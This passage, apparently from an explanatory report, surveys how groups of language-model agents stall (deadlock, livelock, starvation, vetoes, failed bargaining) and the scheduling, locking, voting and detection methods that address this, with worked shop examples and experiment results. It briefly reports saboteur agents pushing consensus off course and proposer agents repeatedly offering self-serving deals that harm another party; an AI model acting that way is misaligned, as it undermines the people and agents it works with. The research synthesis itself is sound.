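These results led Hasan and BusiReddyGari to change their conclusion. The first version of *DPBench*, from February 2026, tested only GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. It concluded that language models struggle with simultaneous decisions and that communication does not solve the problem. Its highest deadlock rates, 95% to 100%, came from tables of three. The second version dropped those tables because even random players deadlocked there about 60% of the time. It added random play, two more models and the changes tested on Gemini. It attributes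 the failure to the rules of interaction rather than to a lack of ability in the models.

The evidence supports this reading fairly well for Gemini, but the samples are small. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%, which would be far too high for an organization that runs hundreds of tasks a day. Nobody has shown that the same changes help the other models as much. With an ordering rule, however, most of the confidence comes from the proof, and the experiment only has to show that agents follow the rule.

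The benchmark also counts some states that are not strictly deadlocks. In the first version, an episode ended once every philosopher held exactly one fork, even though any of them could have released it on the next turn. In sequential play, Claude and Grok failed mostly by waiting too much and running out of turns. Claude spent about 36% of its moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini. The rates are therefore a better measure of how often agents get stuck than of how often they would have stayed stuck.

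Agents deadlocked less often at larger tables. With ten philosophers, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Llama's to 17%. This pattern is probably specific to round tables, where a deadlock requires every philosopher to be waiting for the next. In a shared repository, any two agents can block each other, so adding agents creates more ways to deadlock.

### Taking everything at once, or letting go

An agent can also ask for everything it needs in a single request and start only when it has it all, so it never holds one resource while waiting for another. OS/360 used this method for data files. As it read in a job, it listed every file the job would use and whether the job needed sole control of it. Havender explains that jobs had to keep some files unchanged from one step to the next, so they could not release those files partway through, and that different jobs needed the files in different orders.

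This method leaves resources idle. Suppose a coding task takes an hour and needs the staging server only for the last five minutes. The agent holds the server for the full hour, so the server can support one such task an hour instead of twelve. An agent that needs several popular resources may also starve, because those resources may never all be free at the same time.

Many agents cannot list the resources they will need before they start work. A coding agent sent to fix a wrong total at checkout may have to read half the repository before it knows which file contains the error. If it must name its files in advance, the cautious choice is to name them all, and then only one agent can work at a time.

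To prevent deadlock, an agent could release all the resources it holds whenever it is refused another, then request the whole set again. For a language-model agent, this may mean leaving a file half edited, or setting the edits aside and later merging them into a file that has since changed. Releasing resources can also replace deadlock with livelock. If a coding agent and a test agent each take one resource, fail to get the other, release the one they hold and retry at the same moment, they can repeat this indefinitely. Random delays before retrying usually break the pattern, and they are most needed when the agents are identical.

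Some systems never let agents wait. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) tested a locking system that discarded any operation whose lock was already in use. The test compared it with two other systems, one of which had no controls, across 900 sessions with the older model GPT-4o. In all three workloads, locking eliminated the error being measured.

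Agents that never wait cannot deadlock, but the system silently discarded operations, so part of its success came from leaving work undone. The paper recommends this kind of locking where a wasted model call is worse than a missed contribution. That could suit agents suggesting product descriptions, but it would be a bad choice for the shop's security scans, because a discarded scan looks much like one that found nothing.

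### The banker's algorithm

Dijkstra's banker's algorithm lets agents keep the resources they hold and ask for more in any order. A central program, the banker, prevents circular waiting by refusing some requests even when it has enough to grant them. Dijkstra (1982), in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*, calls a state safe if the banker can grant requests in a way that guarantees every present and future request will succeed within a finite time. The banker grants a request only if the resulting state is safe.

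Each agent must declare in advance the most units it will ever need at one time. Its claim is this maximum minus the units it already holds. To test a state, the banker looks for an agent whose claim is no larger than the number of free units. That agent could certainly finish, so the banker adds its units to the free ones and looks for another. If every agent can finish this way, the state is safe.

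Suppose the shop rents 22 identical test machines:

| | Machines now | Could still need |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1 | 2 |
| Release agent | 5 | 6 |
| Test agent | 11 | 8 |
| Free | 5 | |

This state is safe. The coding agent can finish using the machines that are free now, after which 6 are free. That is enough for the release agent to finish, after which 11 are free, and the test agent needs at most 8.

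Now the test agent asks for one more machine. Five are free, but the banker refuses. Granting the request would leave 4 free, enough for the coding agent to finish and bring the number free to 5. But the release agent might still need 6 more and the test agent 7, so neither would be certain to finish. If the release agent had asked instead, the banker would have agreed, because the release agent would then have needed at most 5 more, which would be free once the coding agent finished.

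NYU's *Operating Systems* (2003), a set of lecture notes, gives the state the banker just avoided as its example of an unsafe state, and stresses that an unsafe state is not necessarily deadlocked. If the test agent needed only three more machines, every agent would finish. The banker therefore sometimes leaves machines idle when allocating them would not have led to deadlock.

The test is quick because the banker never has to try a different order. Suppose it gets stuck with some agents left over. Each of them could need more machines than would be free after all the agents already placed in the order returned theirs. If the remaining agents all ask for their maximum before giving anything back, none of them can finish, so no order would have worked. This is essentially the elimination used on the wait-for graph, except that it uses what agents might ask for later instead of what they are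 asking for now.

Few designers use the banker's algorithm. A computer science lecturer at the University of Virginia knew of no modern software that uses it or anything like it, and says one difficulty is that a useful maximum for what each process will need is often hard to work out in advance. This is even harder for language-model agents. Overstating the maximum to be safe defeats the purpose, because if every agent declares that it might need all 22 machines, only one agent can hold any machines at a time.

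A designer can set the maximum instead of predicting it, for example by limiting each agent to eight machines. This could work well for test machines or calls to an outside service, where any unit will do. It doesn't help with files, since an agent that needs the checkout file cannot use the returns policy instead. The guarantee also depends on agents finishing and returning what they borrowed, which the agents in Lin's account of Cursor's system often failed to do.

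### Dividing the work

If no two agents need the same resource, no agent has to wait for one. The designer can assign each agent its own files, or give each agent its own copy of the whole repository and combine the copies later. With separate copies, agents can edit the same file at the same time, so none of them needs exclusive use of it.

Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a coding system that gives each agent its own copy of the workspace and checks the agents' work when merging it. CAID scored 63.3%, while agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% for a single agent.

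Working on separate copies postpones conflicts until the merge, when agents may not resolve them. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine, and all of them shared a forum and a repository. Agents opened pull requests to add their changes to the main version. In the largest swarms, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those using Opus 4.6 opened 980, but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

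Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but they did so by hardly working together. Anthropic measured how much of each agent's files other agents had written, and the typical agent using these models had written nearly all of its files itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference.

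Agents that work alone avoid conflicts, but they can't make improvements that require changing another agent's code. If the coding agent finds that the best repair is in the payments agent's file, it may write a clumsy workaround in its own file instead. We can't tell from the experiment how much this matters, because all the games were bad, even those made by swarms that shared code well. They didn't run at human speed and had incomprehensible interfaces.

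Dividing the files also leaves a problem when one agent reads what another may change. *CoAgent* describes a test on a live cluster in which a repair agent had to fix every service running a faulty software version. Meanwhile, a trial agent had to set up a small trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version the service was running.

The trial agent read the version number just before the repair agent corrected it. The repair agent had made its list of services before the trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy ran the faulty version. The two agents never changed the same thing, so assigning them separate files or services would not have prevented the error.

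### Locks, retries and a fixed order of agents

If those two agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have ended up with the right version. Database designers call overlapping tasks serializable if the result is the same as running them one at a time in some order. They have two standard ways to achieve serializability.

Under two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps all its locks until it finishes. Under optimistic concurrency control, agents take no locks and make their changes in private. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, the agent discards its work and starts again.

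*CoAgent* tested both on ten pairs of tasks that its designers had chosen to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. It also tested its own method, which tells agents about relevant changes and lets them correct their work. The agents used a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows times for the trial-copy case and the average speed over all ten pairs, relative to running the agents one after the other:

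| Method | Trial-copy case | Result correct? | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
| *CoAgent* | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials across the ten pairs gave a correct result. Two-phase locking corrected most of the errors but caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because the agents read widely and each soon tried to change something the other had locked for reading. In the trial-copy case, this happened after about 16 seconds. The system made the trial agent release its locks and restart, and the agent then had to wait for the repair agent to finish.

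Optimistic control has no deadlocks, but a single conflict can waste a whole task's work. Trials averaged 0.95 restarts, and the agents used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as when they worked one at a time. In the trial-copy case, the trial agent threw away about 32 seconds of work, although only the version number was wrong. Optimistic control also can't check reads that it doesn't detect. *CoAgent* cites a measurement by *S-Bus* in which the tracking system missed 74% of agents' reads on one set of coding tasks.

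These figures are probably close to the worst case for both standard methods, because every pair of tasks conflicted by design and, at least under locking, an agent that restarted lost its memory of the first attempt. If most tasks touch different files, optimistic control would seldom restart an agent. An agent that kept its notes might also redo its work much faster.

*CoAgent* lets agents keep working and notifies them when something they have read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part. In the trial-copy case, the trial agent received the notice after 15.7 seconds and finished correcting the version number 6.4 seconds later.

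However, notices alone can cause livelock. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. The first agent changes *x* to 4. The second is notified and changes *y* to 2, so the first changes *x* to 1, and the second changes *y* to a half. Each correction makes the other agent's work out of date, so they keep halving forever. If the agents had taken turns, each would have finished its task in one step.

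*CoAgent* prevents this by ranking the agents when they start. Earlier agents send notices only to later ones and don't see later agents' changes. If the agent responsible for *x* comes first, it reads *y* as 8, sets *x* to 4 and finishes. The other agent may already have set *y* to 4, based on the old value of *x*. It receives a notice, changes *y* to 2 and finishes. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. This applies the ordering rule to agents instead of resources, and it works because notices that always go from earlier agents to later ones can't form a cycle.

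When a later agent changes something before an earlier agent does, the system undoes the later agent's change, makes the earlier agent's change and, if necessary, repeats the one it undid. Every tool that changes anything must therefore first save what it needs to reverse the change.

An agent cannot take back a payment or an email to a customer. If the release agent emails customers about a new price and an agent earlier in the order then corrects that price, notifying the release agent will not undo the email. *CoAgent* therefore blocks irreversible actions until every earlier agent has finished. This cannot cause circular waiting, since agents wait only for earlier ones, but it does allow starvation. If the first agent in the order never finishes, no later agent can send an email or make a payment. A designer who uses this rule also needs a way to detect a stuck agent and remove it from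 the order.

The correct results depend on three assumptions about the agents:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone, and its task makes sense whichever agents go before it. In the shop, a release must come after its security review, so the designer has to build that requirement into the tasks or the ranking.
- Agents act only through tools that declare what they read and change, and they deal with each notice before doing anything else. An agent with unrestricted access to a command line could break this rule without meaning to.
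- An agent that receives a notice judges correctly whether it matters and repairs the right parts of its work.

The last assumption failed in five of the 100 trials, when an agent received a notice and misjudged its relevance. Stronger models will probably do this less often, but one wrong judgement can still leave the system in the state that the method was meant to prevent. A lock works whether or not the agent understands why it is there, so it may be worth the lost speed for changes where a mistake would be serious, such as changes to the shop's payment settings.

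## Getting proposals past several vetoes

Agents that disagree about what to do need a proposal that every agent with a veto prefers to leaving things as they are. If the security reviewer votes against a release, for example, the agents need a different proposal, because numbering files and rationing servers cannot settle the disagreement. Whether an acceptable proposal reaches a vote and passes depends on three things the designer can set: what happens if the vote fails, who chooses the proposal, and how many yes votes it needs.

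### The fallback and the agenda setter

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) showed how much the agenda setter's power depends on the fallback outcome. In the model, the setter is an official who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 100, and the voter prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to that. If rejection leaves a budget of 80, the voter will accept any budget from 80 to 120. If rejection leaves 40, the voter will accept any budget from 40 to 160. Each unit cut from the fallback budget raises the highest budget the setter can pass by one unit.

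The same thing happens with several vetoes. In the shop's dispute over hours on the staging server, the coding agent wants 2 hours, the release agent wants 5 and the reviewer wants 9. All three must agree, and an indifferent agent votes yes.

| Fallback | What can pass | Coding agent would propose | Reviewer would propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Only 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 hours | 7 to 11 | 7 | 9 |
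| 14 hours | 4 to 14 | 4 | 9 |
| 16 hours | 2 to 16 | 2 | 9 |

A worse fallback ends the stall, but it also makes the choice of agenda setter much more important. With a fallback of 16 hours, the coding agent can get the reviewer to vote for its ideal rule of 2 hours. The reviewer could still veto that rule, but would be no better off. A designer who worsens the fallback to speed up agreement may therefore weaken the protection the veto was meant to provide.

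A fallback can also hurt one agent much more than another. If failing to agree meant releases went out with no testing, the coding agent would be 2 hours from its ideal and the reviewer 9. The coding agent could then refuse any rule that required more than 4 hours of testing. Treating a missed deadline as approval has a similar effect.

### The Polish veto and the lapsing budget

Two political institutions show what happens when the fallback is severe. In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end the session by objecting, a power called the *liberum veto* that historians usually date from 1652. Because the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package, the objection also cancelled everything already agreed. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of them passed no laws. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus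 III, only one Sejm passed any.

A bad fallback puts pressure only on voters who would be worse off under it. Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes that the voter dislikes the fallback, which implies that deputies would accept almost anything rather than lose a whole session's work. But foreign governments and rich nobles paid deputies to break up sessions, and those deputies wanted the sessions to fail. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because a reviewer whose instructions mention only security loses nothing when a release fails.

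The package rule made things worse, since an objection to one law destroyed all the others. A release system has the same flaw if refusing one file cancels every approval collected so far. Limiting each refusal to the item refused would keep the veto and reduce the damage. The Poles instead got round the veto by forming confederations, whose assemblies decided by majority. They abolished the veto in 1791, and their neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795. Poland had other weaknesses, so one can't blame its fall on the voting rule alone.

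Budgets are a better test, because the fallback has changed while the institution stayed much the same. When Congress and the US president fail to agree on spending, funding lapses. In the late 1970s, agencies mostly kept working through these gaps, which lasted from 8 to 17 days. In 1980, the attorney general concluded that the law required agencies to stop all but essential work. For the next ten years, no gap lasted more than three days. The theory predicts this change, but the effect did not last. A gap in 1995–96 lasted 21 days and one in 2025 lasted 43, perhaps because each side had come to expect the public to blame the other.

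Under Spain's constitution, the previous budget continues automatically until parliament passes a new one. This prevents shutdowns but puts little pressure on parliament to agree, and the 2023 budget was still in force in 2025. Until 1987, Oregon's school districts had no such rule. School boards had to ask voters to approve spending above a legal limit, and in some districts that limit was too low to keep the schools open. Some voters still refused, and schools closed. A state-wide vote in 1987 then allowed districts to keep collecting the previous year's amount.

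For the shop, keeping the old version live is like the Spanish rule. It is usually the safe choice, but a stall can then last for months without anyone minding much. A compromise, similar to the American exception for essential work, would be to continue urgent security repairs during a disagreement but make new features wait.

### Majority or unanimity

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) treats the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between the harm of being outvoted and the effort of reaching agreement. Requiring more yes votes reduces the harm, which reaches zero under unanimity, but increases the effort. The best rule has the lowest total of the two, and it need not be a simple majority.

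Suppose five agents vote on a series of proposals. Each proposal has an independent 20% chance of harming each agent, and an agent votes no exactly when the proposal would harm it.

| Yes votes needed | Average number of proposals until one passes | Average number of agents harmed by it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1 | 0 |

Unanimity is the best rule if harming one agent is worse than about three extra rounds of voting. If the harm is only as bad as one to three extra rounds, requiring four votes out of five is best, and if it is less bad than one round, a simple majority is best. Unanimity takes many more rounds in larger groups. With 20 agents, it would take 87 proposals on average to find one that harmed nobody.

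Buchanan and Tullock concluded that different decisions need different rules, with stricter ones where being outvoted could do serious harm. They also expected the time and effort needed for agreement to rise steeply near unanimity, because the last person to consent can hold out for a larger share. The example leaves this out. It also assumes that the proposals vary, and extra rounds don't help if the agenda setter keeps offering the same thing. But a round of voting among AI agents may take a minute, compared with months in a legislature, so the trade-off probably favours stricter rules for agents than for people.

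Unanimity protects only the agents that have a vote. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) weights each agent's consent by its stake in the decision, and notes that anyone who misjudges who is affected will also misjudge whether the decision was authorised. The shop's customers have a large stake in its security but no vote, which is one reason to have a reviewer.

Experiments with language models also suggest that the best rule depends on the decision. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compared voting with consensus rules on a reading test where some questions had no answer in the text. Consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, and stricter thresholds tended to do best. Voting did better overall because most questions had answers. A strict rule is therefore more useful the more often the right decision is to do nothing.

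A majority can also be unstable or unfair. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) shows that the majority answer can shift as agents keep revising their work, so the system needs a rule for when a decision becomes final. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated citizens voted every year for someone to set their taxes, and majorities sometimes exploited the rest.

### Sound vetoes, bad proposals

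The clearest evidence on vetoes among language-model agents comes from Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. Three representatives each had instructions to get the best payoff for their own group. One publicly requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback payoff. The payoffs in one game, case 00, were as follows:

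| | P1 (requested) | P2 (offered) | P3 (fallback) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Requesting party | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third party | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Groups gaining | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The proposer offered P2, which would have given it 77 points, but the requesting party would have lost nine. That party voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone got the fallback, which gave the proposer 41 points. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter would have offered P4 because, of the plans that all three prefer to the fallback, it gives the proposer the most points, 57.

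In the main experiment, Ali ran 60 games of this type with the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B in every role. Each game had two copies of the proposer. Both received the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the last row of the table, which lists how many groups would gain under each plan.

With the counts, the number of games that ended in an agreement benefiting everyone rose from 6 of 60 to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). In an earlier set of 60 games, in which only one copy of the proposer saw the counts and the reminder, the number rose from 1 to 37.

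The voters never saw the counts, and they voted soundly throughout. Of the 120 offers in the main experiment, 37 would have helped everyone, and all of those passed. The other 83 would have harmed the party making the request, and it voted against every one. In all 60 games, that party had asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off.

The fault was in the choice of proposal, but a designer reading a log of the votes would see the requesting party repeatedly blocking deals and might well take away the veto. Without the veto, the group could have carried out 83 plans that harmed one of its members.

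An earlier study by Ali found that majority rule can pass harmful deals in such cases. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game ran twice under each voting rule, once with the messages that accompanied the other representatives' proposals and once without them. Of the 24 offers put to a majority vote, 15 passed, and each of those made at least one group lose points. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both helped everyone. Requiring three yes votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals, given the same offers and ballots.

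Unanimity prevented the harm but seldom led to anything better. Each conflict game had eight plans, and only one benefited everybody. Under unanimity, the other two representatives never nominated that plan in 24 counteroffers, and the agenda setter put it to a final vote only twice. When interests were aligned, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

In the Qwen games, showing the counts improved proposers' choices only to about the level of chance. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, and proposers with counts offered one of them about half the time. The counts seem to have stopped proposers from routinely offering the plan with the highest payoff for themselves, and the proposers may simply have picked any plan marked "3". Each study used a single model in all three roles, with known payoffs, a short menu of plans and one final offer. Nobody has tested the counts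 with mixed models, private information or majority voting.

Agents in a real system rarely have a table of payoffs, but a designer can get something similar by privately asking each agent which proposals it would accept. A simpler change would be to vote on the objecting agent's own plan. This would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games, although Ali did not run it as a separate condition. In the shop, the reviewer could include with every refusal the smallest change that would make it vote yes. The other agents would keep their vetoes, so they could block an unreasonable demand.

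Sometimes no plan can satisfy every agent that holds a veto. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes a trap that uses up the computing budgets of AI-run scams by giving three agents of equal rank incompatible standards. A formalist accepts only an analytic derivation, an engineer demands evidence from running code, and a skeptic rejects premature agreement and raises another objection. They can never all agree, so they keep arguing until an outside limit stops them. A designer could build the same trap by accident, and an easy way to check is to ask each agent for an example of something it would approve.

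The system also needs a way to stop when the agents can't agree. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that always ends within one round once the network is stable. Either the agents agree on the meaning of an answer, they agree only on the verdict, or the procedure aborts and records why. An abort leaves the disagreement unresolved, but it gives the designer a definite point at which to start the fallback.

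### Failing to agree when any agreement would do

Berdoz and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 41.6% of runs with no saboteurs and nothing at stake, but the rate varied widely by model and group size. The larger of the two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed 46.6% of the time, and groups of sixteen 33.3%. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Adding saboteurs made agreement rarer but hardly ever led the honest agents to stop on an invalid result.

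A filter from classical distributed-systems theory can help agents agree despite saboteurs. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while saboteurs pushed towards the extremes. In theory, a suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement if there are at least 3*B* + 1 agents in total, where *B* is the number of saboteurs. The agents often failed to agree even with far fewer saboteurs than this limit allows. The filter sorted each round's proposals and removed the *B* lowest and the *B* highest before any honest agent saw them. Agreement then rose to about 100%.

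The filter helped even without saboteurs. When it removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, all ten trials succeeded, compared with six of ten without it. The agents probably converged more easily because they saw a narrower range of numbers. In a network where agents heard from only some of the others, agreement was already common and the filter made little difference. The agents used a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. A cleverer saboteur could evade the filter by proposing moderate numbers.

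This method suits decisions where any shared answer will do, such as which agent's clock to follow. It would be dangerous for decisions that need a veto. If the shop's agents propose 2, 5 and 9 hours of testing and the filter removes one number from each end, only 5 is left. The filter discards the reviewer's proposal because it is unusual, and it would do the same if the reviewer had found a vulnerability nobody else noticed.

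Newer models are much better at reaching agreement, even when their incentives conflict. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) asked 36 agents to settle on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent earned 20 pence if all 36 chose its preferred colour, 15 pence if they all chose the other, and nothing if they failed to agree. Each could see only its neighbours' choices. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games (72%), compared with 165 of 2,160 (8%) for six older open models. People in similar experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

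Agreement still depended heavily on how the agents were connected. In one network, they formed nine groups of four, with a single link from each group to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached agreement in this network without messages, but it did in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could send them. In the other networks, it succeeded in 111 of 120 games. When agents follow the majority of their neighbours, one group can settle on red and the next on blue, and then neither group has a local reason to change.

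The agents are stalled even though none is waiting for permission and all would gain from agreeing on either colour. More time would seldom have helped, because most games that ended in agreement did so before round 30 and the rest usually plateaued. Letting agents message the whole network can help more. Agents running Mistral Large, one of the older models, agreed in 28 of 30 games when their messages reached the whole network and in none when they reached only neighbours.

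GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded partly because it was less stubborn, meaning that it held out less often against most of its neighbours. Jones and colleagues caution that this may be undesirable elsewhere, such as in a group of misaligned agents. It could also be a weakness in a security reviewer, because a veto is worth little if the reviewer gives in whenever it is outnumbered.

### Bargaining and markets

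In market experiments, AI agents have missed deals, negotiations have expired and prices have hardly moved. Some of these outcomes are stalls, but others have simpler explanations.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example to a livelock, a trading experiment with eleven buyers and eleven sellers. Each had a private price limit and could improve on the best standing offer or accept one from the other side. Six trades a round would have captured all the gains. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers by one cent and made between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average, capturing 36% to 67% of the gains. Human traders in the original 1962 experiment made between five and seven trades.

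Each one-cent move brought buyers and sellers closer, so the market was making very slow progress rather than stuck in a true livelock. Closing a one-dollar gap can take 100 such moves, and a round allowed only 300 turns for the whole market. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, capturing 91% of the gains by the last round, partly because its buyers made larger moves. A minimum increment of ten cents might therefore help, but the experiment did not test one.

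Trading rules can affect the outcome as much as the agents do. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same four buyers and four sellers the same private values under five sets of rules. When all the traders submitted sealed offers and a central program matched the offers, they captured 88.6% of the possible gains. When the rules paired them at random and let each side make one proposal, they captured 56.4%.

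Part of that loss was unavoidable, because random pairing puts some buyers with the wrong sellers. Chupilkin's values imply that even perfect bargainers would have captured only about 84% of the gains on average, making 3.25 trades a period. The agents made 1.91, so about four in ten pairs that could have traded failed to, because their single proposals didn't overlap. These impasses didn't stop the next period from starting. Central matching would have avoided most of the problem.

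A deadline may not help if the agents can't tell how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated the terms of a job. They reached a deal 4% of the time when they learned the time limit only at the start, and 32% of the time when they saw the remaining seconds at every turn. When the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time.

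Ali's proposers made bad offers. Here the offers were almost equally good with and without the countdown, but the agents failed to accept them in time. A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown for this model. The benefit varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals under either form of time limit. Still, a limit in turns is easy to set and seems a sensible default where real time doesn't matter.

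Agents can also agree too readily. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that agents reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and under the experiment's assumptions this delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible gains. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The weak models could have refused these contracts, so a high agreement rate alone does not show that vetoes are working. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weak models.

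Disagreement does little damage when the fallback is good. In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent bargained for self-driving cars and another for human drivers over how to divide a road. When both were told to be aggressive, they agreed in 31.85% of trials, and in only one of the 15 trials in which the two groups had equal traffic. After five rounds without agreement, the system divided the road in proportion to traffic, so the cars would have kept moving. But the experiment discounted the value of a division by 10% for each round of delay, which made the fallback worth about a third less than the same division agreed immediately.

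When both agents had instructions to be fair, they agreed 99.26% of the time. But they sometimes claimed so little that part of the road went unused, and only 72.59% of trials met the standard for using nearly all of it. The agents used Gemma 3 12B, a small model, and each represented a whole population of drivers, so the results are weak evidence of how individual cars would behave.

Unchanged prices are weaker evidence of a stall. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated town based on part of Pokhara, Nepal. A twelvefold increase in tourists raised business revenue 4.62-fold, but wages stayed almost flat and owners changed the prices of only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items. Agents who received a cash gift still had 96.7% of it almost two weeks later.

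The town shows inertia rather than gridlock, because an owner could raise a price without anyone's consent. Even so, agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues say that the menus were also sticky partly by design. AI sellers are not always so passive. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), they undercut one another until they were selling below cost.

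Conversations between the town's agents did stall. The platform limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once, and 97.2% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of this limit. Attempts to leave a conversation, which would presumably have made room for another, failed 97.7% of the time. The agents kept sending invitations despite receiving the same clear error message thousands of times. Their economic actions succeeded about 96% of the time, so anyone watching only the town's trade would have missed the stall.

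## Detecting that the system has stalled

Prevention covers only the stalls that a designer foresaw, so a running system also needs a way to detect when it has stopped making progress. Deadlock is the easiest stall to detect, because accurate reports of which agents are waiting for which others are enough to prove it. There is no comparable proof for a dead agent, livelock or starvation, so detectors for these rely on thresholds, which will sometimes be wrong.

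### Searching for cycles

The simplest detector is a central program that collects the arrows from every waiting agent, combines them into one wait-for graph and looks for a cycle. If each agent waits for one thing at a time, the program can start anywhere and follow the arrows until it reaches an agent that is free to work or one it has already passed. If agents wait for several things at once, it has to follow every branch, and if requests mix "all" and "any", it can use elimination. In the online shop, a lock manager would already have a record of which agent holds each lock and which agents are waiting for it, so it could run this search whenever it refuses a request.

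According to Knapp, a correct detector must eventually find every deadlock and report only deadlocks that exist. A central detector stops finding deadlocks if it crashes. On a large system, the traffic to and from it can also slow everything down, though this is a minor concern with four agents.

Out-of-date reports can break the second condition. Suppose that at 10:00 the coding agent, which has the checkout file, reports that it is waiting for the test agent's staging server. At 10:01 the test agent releases the server and the coding agent takes it, but the update is slow to reach the central program. At 10:02 the test agent asks for the checkout file and reports that it is waiting for the coding agent. The central program now has two arrows that form a cycle, although the two waits never overlapped. Database designers call this a phantom deadlock.

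Two-phase locking would have prevented this phantom, because it forbids an agent from requesting a lock after releasing one. Knapp cites a proof that, under two-phase locking, phantoms arise only when a transaction aborts spontaneously. This exception matters for AI agents because they crash fairly often and people cancel them halfway through a task.

The detector can rule out phantom deadlocks by checking twice. It numbers every lock it grants and every request it receives, and when it finds a cycle, it queries all the agents again. If each request is still waiting on the same grant as before, every arrow in the cycle existed for the whole time between the two rounds, so the arrows all existed at once and the deadlock was real.

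### Sending a probe round the circle

*Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) describes a method that needs no central program. A waiting agent sends a short message called a probe to the agent it is waiting for. Each waiting agent passes the probe on in the same way, and if the probe returns to the agent that started it, there is a cycle.

Suppose the shop's four agents are in this position:

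| Agent | Has | Is waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Checkout file | Staging server |
| Test agent | Staging server | Test accounts |
| Reviewer | Test accounts | Release package |
| Release agent | Release package | Checkout file |

A probe contains three names: the agent that started the search, the sender and the receiver. If the coding agent starts, the probe travels as follows:

1. The coding agent sends (coding, coding, test) to the test agent.
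2. The test agent is also waiting, so it notes that the coding agent depends on it and sends (coding, test, reviewer).
3. The reviewer does the same and sends (coding, reviewer, release).
4. The release agent sends (coding, release, coding).

The coding agent receives a probe that it started, so it is deadlocked.

If the reviewer had been working, it would have discarded the probe, and the probe would not have returned. An agent also discards a probe if it has already passed one on for the same search, or if it has already granted what the sender wanted. This last rule prevents phantoms like the one at 10:02. Chandy and colleagues prove that the method reports no false deadlocks and finds every cycle that is complete when a search begins. If every agent starts a search when it begins to wait, the agent that completes the cycle will find it.

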